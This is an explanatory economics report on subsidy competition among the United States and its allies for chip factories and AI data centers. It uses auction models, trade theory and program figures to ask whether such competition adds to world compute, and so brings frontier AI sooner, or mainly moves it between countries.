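# Subsidy competition among allied states and its effect on frontier AI timelines

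## What governments offer AI companies, and what sets the pace of AI

In a subsidy competition, governments try to outbid one another for the same investment with grants, tax breaks, cheap inputs or faster permits. In AI, they compete for chip factories, data centers, the laboratories that train models, and the researchers who work there. The United States competes with the United Kingdom, members of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, all treaty allies or close partners. Gulf states and India bid too. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to host some of the computing that Silicon Valley is considering moving offshore, according to *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington.

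The United States and Finland, a NATO member, competed for data center investment through the autumn of 2026. On September 9 Google (2026) announced plans to invest at least €13 billion in Finland during 2027 and 2028, in data centers and supporting infrastructure at Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. Finland had been courting such projects, and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo called attracting more investment "a top priority", as Hong (2026) reported in *Meet the data center capital of Europe*. Microsoft and TikTok already had plans there. Google chose its new locations with the local grid operator and Business Finland, a government agency, according to Techzine's *Google to invest €13B in Finnish AI infrastructure*.

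Five days after the announcement, President Trump posted that he was unhappy with the plan and wanted Google to reconsider. He wrote that Google had found American permits too hard to get (ServerNews, 2026, *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии*). In October the Finnish licensing authority required Google's subsidiary to suspend site preparation at Muhos and Kajaani until the environmental reviews were complete (Hong, 2026, *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers*). On November 19 the US Senate passed a bill to shorten permit reviews for power plants and transmission lines. A day later Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He named the Finnish project but did not explain how the tax would work (Mollman, 2026, *Trump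 threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

If Google gives in and builds in Texas instead, on the same schedule, the world has the same number of AI chips, but some are in a different country. If Finland can connect the buildings to power a year before any American site could, the chips start work a year sooner, and whatever they help to train may arrive sooner too. Competition among allies brings powerful AI forward if the second case is the usual one, but otherwise it mostly determines where companies build it and who pays.

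### From chip factory to model

A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its day, depends on a long production chain. A manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC makes processors designed by a company such as Nvidia. Other manufacturers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can feed data to the processor fast enough. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into an accelerator, the chip that does the arithmetic for AI. Server makers mount accelerators in racks, and a data center supplies the racks with electricity, cooling and network connections. Frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic own or rent data centers and use the compute (computing power, measured in chips or operations) to train models, run experiments and serve customers.

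OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. By December it was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which together draw more than 200 megawatts, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026).

Any link in the supply chain can hold up the rest. A factory that doubles its output of processors adds no accelerators that year if memory has run short, and finished accelerators sit in a warehouse if the data center has no power. So the effect of an incentive depends on whether it supports the link that is in short supply.

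| Incentive | How it works | Links it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The state pays part of the cost of construction | Chip factories, packaging plants, some data centers |
| Tax credit | The company subtracts a share of its spending from its tax bill | Chip factories, research at labs |
| Sales-tax exemption | The company pays no sales tax on servers and other equipment | Data centers, above all in American states |
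| Cheap power | The state cuts the tax on electricity or holds down its price | Data centers, chip factories |
| Fast permit | Officials approve construction or a grid connection sooner | Data centers, power plants, chip factories |
| Public purchase of compute | A government rents computing time for its researchers or agencies, which gives the builder a sure customer | Data centers, labs |
| Visa | Foreign engineers and researchers get in more quickly or on easier terms | Labs, chip factories short of trained staff |

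Trump's threatened tax belongs on the same list as the subsidies, though it encourages companies to build at home by raising the cost of building abroad instead of lowering the cost at home.

Some incentives are worth much more to a company than others. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center, worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and changed one condition at a time. In the American version, a one-year delay reduces that value by $543 million and a doubling of electricity prices reduces it by $441 million. Removing the usual state tax incentives reduces it by $338 million, about as much as a six-month delay. Cash and tax breaks matter little because servers and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the capital cost, by Bank of America's figures, and cost about the same everywhere. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*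 (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, used a different method and similarly found that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 percent across 85 countries.

These numbers depend on the Carnegie paper's assumption of a high price for computing time, $10 for an hour on one GB200. The paper draws mostly on public data and presents its conclusions as tentative. If prices fell and profit margins shrank, the cost of electricity would matter more. But companies have behaved much as the model predicts. In October 2026, Microsoft left a British data center project because of delays in getting electricity (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). James Mercer, who advises data center developers, said American opposition to data centers was pushing the big cloud companies "toward wherever power shows up first" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *While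 Americans turn against data centers, Brazil offers tax breaks*).

In the Carnegie model, 5 percent more steady revenue raises the value of the data center by about 8.5 percent, while a year's delay lowers it by about 5.5 percent. Public purchase of compute would therefore be a strong incentive, provided the government's order adds to private demand. Where customers are already waiting for chips, the government rents hours that other customers would have used.

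The incentives also differ in how they affect when AI arrives. A sales-tax exemption makes the same data center cheaper in one state than in another, while a quick grid connection lets it start operating earlier.

### What a subsidy adds and what it moves

Suppose that country A subsidizes ten companies to build one data center each, at a cost of €1 billion per data center. Suppose also that its officials know what each company would have done without the subsidy, which real officials can only estimate. Four companies would have built in country A anyway, so their subsidies are a windfall. Five would have built the same data centers in country B, so their investment is relocated. One would have built nothing anywhere, so only its €1 billion is additional investment.

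The but-for share is the part of the subsidized investment that would not have come to country A without the subsidy. Here it is six projects in ten, five relocated and one additional. Worldwide, the subsidy added one project in ten.

Suppose instead that the last company would also have built in country B. The but-for share in country A would still be 60 percent, but additional investment worldwide would be zero. The gap can be wider. If A and B offer a company identical subsidies and it picks A, A's auditors can truthfully report that the subsidy was decisive and that the but-for share was 100 percent, because the company would have gone to B without A's offer. Yet the company would still have built in one of the two countries if neither had offered anything. A high but-for share is therefore evidence about investment in one place, and the effect on worldwide investment needs a separate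 estimate. Economists' models of bidding between governments mostly concern when the local and worldwide effects differ.

If faster permits let a data center open in 2027 instead of 2029, the eventual number of data centers is unchanged, but the world has more chips running for those two years. When estimating AI timelines, it makes sense to count that investment as additional during that period.

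Finland's tax break for data centers was probably a windfall. Until the end of June 2026 they paid an electricity tax of 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a general rate of 2.24 cents. Moving them to the general rate would bring the state €47 million a year, according to *Betänkande FiUB 28/2025 rd* (2025), a report from the finance committee of the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament. The IEA's *Lowering electricity tax level of class II* records that the government planned a tax credit to compensate data centers that met certain criteria. On September 1 the government dropped all new support. Finance Minister Riikka Purra said that Finland's appeal to investors did not depend on tax subsidies, according to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026). Google announced its €13 billion investment eight days later.

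The arithmetic supports Purra's view. A data center drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would save about €19 million a year at the old tax rate. By the Carnegie paper's estimate, a facility of that size running at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, so the tax break comes to less than 1 percent of revenue. Finland also has advantages that cost its treasury nothing: a cold climate, which makes cooling cheaper, and plenty of low-carbon electricity, as Reuters' *Google to invest $15 billion AI infrastructure in Finland* notes. The dates alone are weak evidence for Purra's view, since Google must have settled most of its plan while the new support was still on offer, but it did go ahead with the announcement after the support had gone.

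Relocation is often what a government wants. Trump defended his threat by pointing to American jobs and the lead over China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to host more of the world's compute, call for a shift in relative progress, not an overall acceleration. A program can therefore meet its goal without changing when powerful AI arrives.

### Public money beside private money

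The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US GDP, according to Carnegie's June paper. It puts worldwide spending on data centers by companies and governments at almost $1 trillion.

Public programs are small next to the American companies' spending. In July 2026 the European Union opened bidding for seven "gigafactories", data centers with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It offered €10 billion and hoped to attract €20 billion of private money (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*), but only about €1 billion of its offer had been committed (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*). The American companies spend €10 billion in about six days. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds chip factories in the United States, set aside $39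 billion for manufacturing grants over several years, about three weeks of the same companies' spending.

This comparison somewhat understates what governments offer. Chip-factory grants fund a part of the supply chain that data center budgets pay for only indirectly, through the price of chips, and a modest sum there could matter if factories limit supply. Tax exemptions reduce revenue, so they don't appear in any spending program. A faster permit costs the treasury almost nothing, but by the Carnegie estimates it can be worth more to a company than a generous tax break.

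### Timelines and how researchers measure progress

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a prediction of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Two forecasters who agree about the speed of progress will still give different dates if one means a system that can do the work of a software engineer and the other means a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

Researchers track the pace of AI progress partly with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that they give to each new model. A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in 2025, partly avoids this problem by measuring ability as the length of tasks a model can complete. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

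AI progress comes from more compute and from better methods, which get more capability out of the same compute. Researchers find those methods by running experiments, which also require compute. Subsidies for factories and data centers therefore affect compute directly and methods indirectly, while visas affect the supply of researchers.

The compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since 2010, according to a 2022 estimate that Lokshin cites. At that rate, a one-off increase of 10 percent equals less than a month of growth. Economists would call this a level effect, in which the total rises once and then grows at the old rate. A growth effect is a lasting change in the rate itself, so its consequences build up every year. One subsidized data center can only raise the level. Changing the growth rate would take something like a chip industry that expands faster every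 year than it would have without the subsidy.

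## When a subsidy adds investment and when it only moves it

A company that wants to build a factory or data center can usually choose among several places. It hires consultants to draw up a shortlist, asks each government for an offer, and takes each offer back to the others. In Microeconomic Insights' *Bidding for Firms*, the Berkeley economist Cailin Slattery compares this process to an English auction, in which bids rise and the last remaining bidder wins. Black and Hoyt had already modeled it as an auction in *Bidding for firms* (1989).

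The auction also determines the size of the subsidy. The company compares sites by adding what the project would earn at each one to the subsidy offered there. Bidding stops when the losing government has offered the most it is willing to pay, so the winner pays just enough to match the total at the losing site.

### One project, two bidders

Suppose a data center would be worth $10.0 billion to its owner in country A and $9.8 billion in country B. Country A values hosting it at $0.5 billion, counting jobs, tax revenue and anything else its government cares about. The outcome depends on how much B values hosting.

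| | B values hosting at $0.6bn | B values hosting at $0.8bn |
|---|---|---|
| Best total offer from A | $10.5bn | $10.5bn |
| Best total offer from B | $10.4bn | $10.6bn |
| Winner | A | B |
| Subsidy the winner pays | $0.4bn | $0.7bn |
| Company's choice if neither country bids | A | A |

If B values hosting at $0.6 billion, A wins and pays $0.4 billion. The payment makes sense for A, because the company would otherwise accept B's offer. But if neither country had bid, A would have had the same data center without paying a subsidy. The bidding's only effect is to move $0.4 billion from A's taxpayers to the company.

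If B values hosting at $0.8 billion, B wins by paying $0.7 billion, and the project moves to the site where it earns less. The company ends up with $10.5 billion instead of $10.0 billion. B gains $0.1 billion after paying the subsidy, and A loses the $0.5 billion that hosting was worth to it. Together, the three are $0.1 billion better off than without the subsidies, but the company still builds only one data center, as it would have without them.

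The higher bidder does not always win. In the first case, B offers $0.6 billion and loses to an offer of $0.4 billion. Slattery (2022) noted in a draft of *Bidding for Firms* that six American cities and counties each offered Amazon more for its second headquarters than the two winners combined. *An Efficient War Between The States* (Platt, 1997) reached the same result in a model where companies accept a smaller subsidy in return for lower wages.

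The effect on AI timelines depends on why the project is worth $0.2 billion less in B. If electricity costs more there, the move costs money but doesn't delay the chips. If the grid connection comes later, the move also delays them. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs $543 million, so if delay explains the whole $0.2 billion gap, B's subsidy would have delayed the chips by roughly four months. Places with slow grids need the most cash to compete with places that have faster ones, so bidding with cash can slow AI progress slightly.

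### How much a general subsidy adds to the world total

Unlike a bid for one project, a tax credit open to every buyer of servers reaches some buyers who are deciding whether to order one more rack. How much more they buy depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price sellers receive rises by 1 percent.

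A subsidy at rate s opens a gap of that size between what sellers receive and what buyers pay. The buyers' price falls by part of s and the sellers' price rises by the rest. The split has to make the extra purchases equal the extra output, which gives:

change in quantity ≈ s × (demand elasticity × supply elasticity) / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

The table applies the formula to a 5 percent subsidy on all compute, with a demand elasticity of 1.5. The elasticities are illustrative, not estimates of the real market.

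| | Supply elasticity 0.2 | Supply elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Change in the price sellers receive | +4.4% | +2.1% |
| Change in the price buyers pay | −0.6% | −2.9% |
| Public money per extra dollar of compute | about $5.70 | about $1.20 |

A supply elasticity of 0.2 describes a market in which factories are full or data centers are waiting for power. Sellers can hardly produce more, so subsidized buyers mostly bid up prices, and almost nine-tenths of the subsidy goes to whoever owns the scarce chips, memory or grid connections.

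The right elasticity also depends on the period. A chip factory takes years to build, so a subsidy that adds little compute next year could add more in five years. In the meantime, higher prices give sellers a reason to expand and some of the money to do it.

The formula assumes that the subsidy covers the whole market. If countries with a third of world demand offer the 5 percent subsidy and the others offer nothing, the average rate worldwide is about 1.7 percent. World compute then rises by about 0.3 percent with scarce supply and 1.4 percent with flexible supply. Compute inside the subsidizing countries rises by more, because some of it moves there from other countries. If the remaining countries respond with subsidies, the world total rises further. Rivalry between governments can therefore increase the world's compute even if each government cares only about its own share.

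### When competition brings new projects

A subsidy adds a project if the project would lose money at every possible site without one. If a chip factory would lose money in Ohio but make money in Taiwan, a subsidy to build it in Ohio only moves it, since the company would have built it in Taiwan. Suppose instead that a data center would lose $0.1 billion in either country A or country B, its two best sites, and that hosting it is worth $0.3 billion to A. Just over $0.1 billion from A is enough to make the company build. If B then offers up to $0.25 billion, A has to pay $0.25 billion for the same data center. Competition adds a project like this only if it prompts a subsidy from a government that would otherwise have offered nothing.

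Bidding can also make a company build more than it had planned. Lapointe and Morand (2019), in *Subsidy Bidding Wars and the Structure of Multi-Plant Firms*, modeled a company that can divide its investment among several plants. In their model, the company invests more and makes its plants more different from one another to receive larger subsidies. The subsidies therefore add investment, though the company may have chosen the form of that investment to please governments instead of customers.

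Some companies have profitable projects but can't borrow enough to build them all. A grant lets them build sooner, and even a windfall can add investment if the company spends it on its next data center. The largest American technology companies probably don't face this borrowing limit, given how much they already spend, but younger companies that buy chips with borrowed money and rent them out may face it.

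Companies may also build too little because some of the benefits go to others. Garcia-Milà and McGuire modeled a newcomer that makes existing companies in the area more productive, and found it efficient for a community to tax the newcomer less. But if those benefits stay in the area, a government that attracts the company takes them away from another place.

Knowledge that crosses borders can raise output worldwide. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) found that chip factories become cheaper to run as they gain experience and that factories in other countries benefit too. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the knowledge spreads through joint research, engineers who change jobs and customers who place orders in several countries. A subsidy in one country could therefore reduce costs in another. But if companies withhold their technology,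 foreign factories lose business to the subsidized one and learn little from it. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet simulated a subsidy race, so it is unclear whether one country's chip subsidies make another's more or less useful.

Governments can also compete by reducing delays. For example, one might promise a grid connection in 12 months and another might respond by offering nine. But when transformers or grid engineers are scarce, moving one company to the front of the queue moves another back. Faster approval adds compute when it removes unnecessary waiting or leads to more power capacity.

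### Subsidies that take sales from foreign rivals

Governments sometimes subsidize a company to help it take sales from a foreign one. James Brander and Barbara Spencer set out the theory in 1985 for industries with few producers, where companies earn profits that a rival could take. *The effects and policy implications of state aids to industry* (Besley and Seabright, 1999) describes the resulting subsidies as sensible for each country but wasteful for all of them together.

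Suppose two companies, one in country A and one in country B, make identical chips at $40 each and sell them to buyers in other countries. The price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of chips sold, in millions. Without subsidies, each company sells 20 million chips at $60 and earns $400 million. Country A then promises its company $15 a chip. The company in B expects more competition and cuts its output to 15 million, while the company in A sells 30 million. The price falls to $55. A's company earns $900 million, of which $450 million is subsidy, so A is $50 million better off. B's company earns $175 million less than before.

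B has the same reason to subsidize. When each government chooses its best subsidy given the other's, both pay $12 a chip. Each company sells 24 million chips at $52, and each country earns $288 million after the cost of the subsidy, down from $400 million without subsidies. Both countries would gain from an agreement to stop, but the companies' customers would lose, because the subsidies let them buy 48 million chips instead of 40 million, at a lower price. If the chips were AI accelerators, the subsidies would give the world a fifth more of them.

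In the example, either company can make as many chips as it likes at $40 each. If their factories were already full, the subsidies would bring few or no extra chips that year and would mostly add to profits. Buyers can also gain little in practice. Besley and Seabright cite a simulation of the aircraft industry in which Airbus's entry helped consumers much less than it hurt Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. They conclude that Europe's aid to Airbus was good for Europe but excessive for the world.

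Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, model governments that each subsidize their own company's research to win a larger share of a profitable industry. Together, the governments spend more than is in their joint interest. The extra research could still speed up AI if it produced better methods, though less so if the companies duplicated much of one another's work.

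### Does bidding send projects to the right place?

Black and Hoyt argued that bidding can be efficient. In their model, as Platt describes it, places differ in the level and cost of their public services because larger communities can provide some services more cheaply. A town with spare capacity in its water system, for example, could serve a new factory at little extra cost and pass some of the saving on to the company. If companies know how the places differ, the bids can lead them to the efficient location.

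Besley and Seabright show that bidding can send a project to the country where the combined gain is largest, even if the project affects the neighbors. In one of their examples, country A gains 5 from hosting a company and 3 if the company settles in country B. B gains 3 from hosting and nothing otherwise, and the company itself has no preference. A will pay no more than 2 to host the company, while B will pay up to 3, so the company goes to B. The two countries then gain 6 in total, compared with 5 if it had gone to A. The governments could have reached the same result much more cheaply by agreeing not to bid against each other.

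Slattery tested the argument on about 400 deals that American states made with companies between 2002 and 2017. In the average deal, the company promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years. Slattery identified the runner-up state for each deal, then used the auction rule to estimate how much companies cared about taxes, wages and other local conditions, and how much each state was willing to pay.

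Without the state subsidies Slattery studied, about half of the companies would have chosen another state, and the combined value to companies and states would have been about 4 percent lower, according to Slattery's summary in Microeconomic Insights. The states paid about $40 billion and received $13 billion in benefits. After Slattery subtracted a cautious estimate of what companies spend on location consultants, the gain from competition fell to 1.2 percent. Slattery (2025) concluded in the published paper, *Bidding for Firms*, that companies receive all of the gain.

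The auction model always shows at least a small gain from competition, as Slattery explained in the 2022 draft. It assumes that each state knows what a company is worth to it, so no state can regret winning. The study can therefore estimate the size of the gain under that assumption, but it can't test whether the gain exists. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, notes that, by Slattery's earlier calculations, overestimating a project's value by 6 percent would eliminate the gain. States probably make errors of that size. Research by Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland, which the group cites, found that most estimates of how many other local jobs a project will create ignore rising local costs, which reduce the number by about a quarter. Slattery also found that governors facing re-election pay more for a factory, so a state's bid may partly reflect what the project is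 worth to the governor.

Slattery's model begins after a company has decided to build, so the number of projects is the same with or without subsidies. In the model, half of the projects would have gone elsewhere without them. The study supports the claim that subsidies can move large projects, but it does not estimate how much investment they add. The effect on location also varies between studies. Slattery notes that Evan Mast found very little effect from tax breaks in New York counties, possibly because that study covered smaller companies that were tied to their area.

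Ossa, an economist then at the University of Chicago, modeled the American states together and, in an early version of the study, found subsidy competition less efficient than Slattery did. In Ossa's model, states gained from attracting companies mostly at the expense of other states, and real income in manufacturing could be up to 3.9 percent higher if they stopped competing. Slattery examined each deal separately and assumed that states would not change their general tax rates. Ossa gave more weight to the benefits companies get from being near each other, which one state gains and another loses when a company moves. Frontier labs and chip factories also tend to cluster, so Slattery's estimate may be too favorable for AI.

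Clustering also causes problems when companies arrive one after another. Besley and Seabright give an example with two companies and two countries. The countries gain most, 14 in total, if B attracts the first company and A the second. But A will have to pay 6 to win the second company if B hosts the first, while B will pay only 3 to win the second if A hosts the first. Both governments foresee this, which makes A more eager than B to win the first company. A wins it and B gets the second, for a total gain of 12 before subsidies. The countries would have done better if each could have committed in advance to its later bids.

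A cap on future subsidies would make early bids more accurate, but Besley and Seabright warn that it would also weaken later bids, which direct companies to the places that benefit most. They see no case for compulsory limits on subsidies for new plants that a multinational could put in several countries. They are more open to limits where production in one country affects foreign competitors that have no say in the bargaining. They name semiconductors as a possible example, because a chipmaker's costs fall as its output grows, so a subsidy that increases one company's sales can leave its rivals with higher costs.

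## Chip-factory subsidies: what allied governments paid and what was built

A chip factory, or fab, can cost tens of billions of dollars, and a chipmaker can build one in any country with enough power, water and engineers. Between 1990 and 2022 the American share of the world's fab capacity fell from about 37 percent to about 10 percent, while Taiwan and South Korea attracted much of the new construction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). A chip shortage during the pandemic forced carmakers to cut production. Between 2021 and 2023 the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted new support for chipmakers.

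### Money promised and money paid

The American CHIPS Act supports chipmakers mainly through grants, which the Commerce Department awards project by project, and a tax credit. The credit has no cap and goes to any eligible company that builds a fab or a factory for chipmaking equipment. It originally covered 25 percent of the cost of buildings and equipment, and Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025. For almost every company, the credit is worth more than the grants and loans, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Trump Tax Bill to Boost Biden’s Chip Tax Credit to 30%* (2025). Only projects that begin construction before the end of 2026 qualify, though the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee want to extend the credit, Leddy reported in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*.

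By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress. Intel had received $7.9 billion of the money paid out. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about a tenth of Intel's shares in return for the rest of its grant plus money from a defense program. It also dropped the construction milestones that Intel had not met. The department now counts Intel's six projects as complete because the company has spent enough on them, whether or not the fabs are running. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of the roughly $23 billion promised to them, nearly all of it for reaching milestones.

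Commerce also cancelled $7.8 billion in awards from an $11 billion budget for chip research. It cancelled or paused its awards for advanced packaging.

The cost of the tax credit is harder to measure. The US Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* estimates that it will reduce revenue by $23 billion between 2026 and 2035. Companies that owe too little tax to use the credit can take cash instead. The Treasury's *Mandatory Funding Levels* puts those payments at $2.2 billion for fiscal 2025, rising to $4.7 billion for 2027.

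Announced private investment is far larger. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted more than $640 billion in 140 American projects, according to I-Connect007's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit*. A 35 percent credit on all of that would cost $224 billion. Even if the cash payments stayed at their 2027 level through 2035, the payments and lost revenue together would total less than a third of that cost. The Treasury apparently expects much of the announced investment to come late, to fall outside the credit or not to happen.

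The European total also mixes different kinds of money. In a June 2026 evaluation, the European Commission credited the EU Chips Act with more than €80 billion in investment. Of this, €32 billion is the combined public and private cost of eleven factories for which the Commission has approved state aid. More than €20 billion belongs to a research program that runs up to first industrial use, and about €25 billion to projects still in preparation. The factory subsidies come from national budgets, not the EU budget. Comparing the €80 billion with the $39 billion that Congress set aside for factories would therefore be misleading.

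### What share of a factory the public pays for

The programs are easier to compare by the share of a factory's cost that each government covers.

| Place | Support | Public share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States: Samsung, Texas | $4.7bn grant on $37bn, plus the 35% credit | up to 48% |
| United States: TSMC, first three Arizona fabs | $6.6bn grant on $65bn, plus a credit of 25% to 35% | up to 35–45% |
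| Germany: TSMC and partners, Dresden | €5bn grant on more than €10bn | up to 50% |
| Germany: Intel, Magdeburg (cancelled) | €10bn offer on about €30bn | about 33% |
| Japan: TSMC and partners, Kumamoto | up to ¥1.2tn on more than $20bn | about 40% |
| South Korea | credit for large chipmakers since 2025 | 20% |
| Taiwan | credit on advanced equipment since 2023 | up to 5% |

These figures are mostly upper limits, because some spending doesn't qualify. Taiwan also gives a 25 percent credit for research, and American states and counties add their own incentives. Still, Taiwan, where the most advanced chipmaking is concentrated, pays the least toward a new fab, and the countries trying to attract fabs from Asia pay a third to a half of the cost.

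Allied governments' subsidies roughly cover the extra cost of building a fab outside Taiwan. The market research firm IDC, cited by the European Commission, estimates that a fab that costs €1 in Taiwan costs €1.45 in the EU, so a subsidy of 31 percent of the EU cost closes the gap. TrendForce quotes TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, as saying that construction costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. The machines cost about the same everywhere, so the gap for a whole fab is smaller. If construction makes up a fifth of the cost in Taiwan, an American fab costs 1.6 to 1.8 times as much and needs a subsidy of 38 to 44 percent to close the gap.

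A subsidy that only cancels the extra cost of a site outside Taiwan makes that site as attractive as Taiwan, but it gives the company no new reason to build more fabs in total. Subsidies don't fully offset the extra cost of TSMC's overseas fabs, which the company expects to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later.

### From offer to factory

TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and planned to start production in 2026. In January 2024, still waiting for a grant, it postponed the start by at least a year, citing uncertainty about the funding as one reason. The Commerce Department made the final award in November 2024, more than two years after the CHIPS Act became law. Samsung also delayed its Texas fab while it waited, and GlobalFoundries held back construction plans in New York until Congress acted. The companies had an interest in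 blaming the government, and Samsung may have had other reasons, but the wait for grants probably delayed some of the fabs.

Customer demand has since driven the pace of TSMC's expansion in Arizona. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that TSMC had moved the second fab's start from 2028 to the second half of 2027 at the urging of American clients. The first fab has been producing in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC raised its American commitment from $65 billion to $165 billion in 2025 and added another $100 billion in July 2026, citing demand from American customers (Fortune (2026)). The $6.6 billion grant has not increased and now equals less than 3 percent of the total commitment.

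Without American pressure or money, TSMC would probably have built most of this capacity in Taiwan. In October 2026 it planned to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six overseas (张, *台积电法说会*). Some of the Arizona capacity could still add to TSMC's total if Taiwan runs short of land, electricity or engineers.

In Japan, TSMC finished its first Kumamoto fab in 2024, with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso among its partners. It makes older types of chip, mainly for cameras and cars. TSMC is now building a fab for leading-edge chips next to it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the first fab made the second easier, because TSMC already had partners, suppliers and local training programs. If so, Japan's subsidy for the first fab also gave the country a site that TSMC could expand when demand for AI chips rose.

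TSMC's Dresden fab, which it owns with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, should start production in late 2027 and reach full capacity in 2029. The European Commission calls public money essential to the project, and calls Saxony's network of suppliers, researchers and skilled workers decisive for the choice of location. These claims are compatible if the money brought the fab to Europe and the network led TSMC to choose Dresden. Neither shows whether TSMC would have built the same capacity in Asia without the subsidy. The answer matters little for AI, because Dresden will make chips for cars and industrial machines, several generations behind those in AI accelerators.

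Intel's plan for Magdeburg was the most ambitious European project. In March 2022 the company announced a fab for chips more advanced than any then in production, and the German government offered €10 billion. IDC estimated that this was enough to offset the extra cost of building in Europe. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, so Germany kept its €10 billion. According to the Commission's evaluation, Intel dropped the project because it was losing money and market share, its new chief executive wanted to build only where demand was clear, and no customers had committed to buying the chips. Intel has also delayed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030 and warned that it may cancel the fab if it doesn't find customers.

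The memory maker Micron won $6.2 billion in subsidies for its American projects in 2024 and another $275 million in 2025. New York State also offered up to $5.5 billion for a group of fabs near Syracuse. In November 2025 Micron postponed the opening of the first fab from 2028 to late 2030. The county blamed shortages of labor and supplies. The site also needed a federal environmental review because Micron planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetland.

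GAO describes an unnamed company that postponed two projects by two years to add another elsewhere that would open sooner. The description fits Micron, which added a second fab in Idaho. If it is Micron, the company delayed its New York projects to build faster in Idaho, which should bring memory to market earlier. It is less clear what Micron would have done without American aid. It already makes memory in Taiwan and Japan, and Japan subsidizes its Hiroshima factory, so some of the American capacity would probably have been built in Asia otherwise.

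Rapidus is the best candidate for investment that would not have happened without subsidies. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with about ¥7 billion of their own money, to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido from 2027. The OECD recorded ¥330 billion in early state support, and by spring 2025 the government had promised about ¥1.7 trillion. No private investor would have paid for this alone, and because Rapidus was a new company, it had no planned factory elsewhere for the subsidies to move to Japan. But it still has to show that it can make good chips in volume and find buyers for them, which Intel could not do for Magdeburg. It also competes for engineers and equipment with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so it may slow their expansion and offset some of the capacity it adds.

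### Tariffs and investment pledges

The Trump administration prefers to make companies pay for moving factories to the United States. In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs would bring factories to America more effectively. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that grants of 4 percent or less of a project's cost were more appropriate than the larger ones the previous administration had negotiated. TSMC and Micron got under 4 percent by pledging to invest more, without giving money back.

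A tariff and a subsidy can both move a fab, but the company ends up with less under the tariff. Suppose a fab would be worth $10 billion to its owner in Taiwan and $8 billion in Arizona. A subsidy of just over $2 billion makes the company choose Arizona, and it ends up with about $10 billion. A tariff that cuts the value of the Taiwanese fab by more than $2 billion also makes the company choose Arizona, but it ends up with $8 billion and American taxpayers pay nothing.

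Suppose a second fab would be worth $1 billion in Taiwan and would lose $1 billion in Arizona. A subsidy of just over $2 billion would move this fab too, but a tariff that costs the company more than $1 billion would make it not worth building anywhere. Tariffs can therefore reduce the world's capacity where subsidies would only have moved it. They also raise prices for American buyers, including companies that buy AI chips for data centers.

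The administration has used tariffs mostly to bargain. According to Tom's Hardware, a trade agreement with Taiwan lowered the tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent in return for $250 billion in planned Taiwanese investment in the United States. Under terms the Commerce Department announced in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States may import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of the chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity afterward. The more capacity TSMC plans in Arizona, the more chips it can import from Taiwan without the chip tariff.

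In 2025, Japan accepted a similar deal for $550 billion and South Korea accepted one for $350 billion. Japan's money was to come largely as loans and guarantees from state-owned lenders, and South Korea set aside $150 billion for shipbuilding, so only part of either sum could go to chip factories. Still, these deals reverse the usual roles in a subsidy competition, because one ally's public lenders are helping to finance factories in another.

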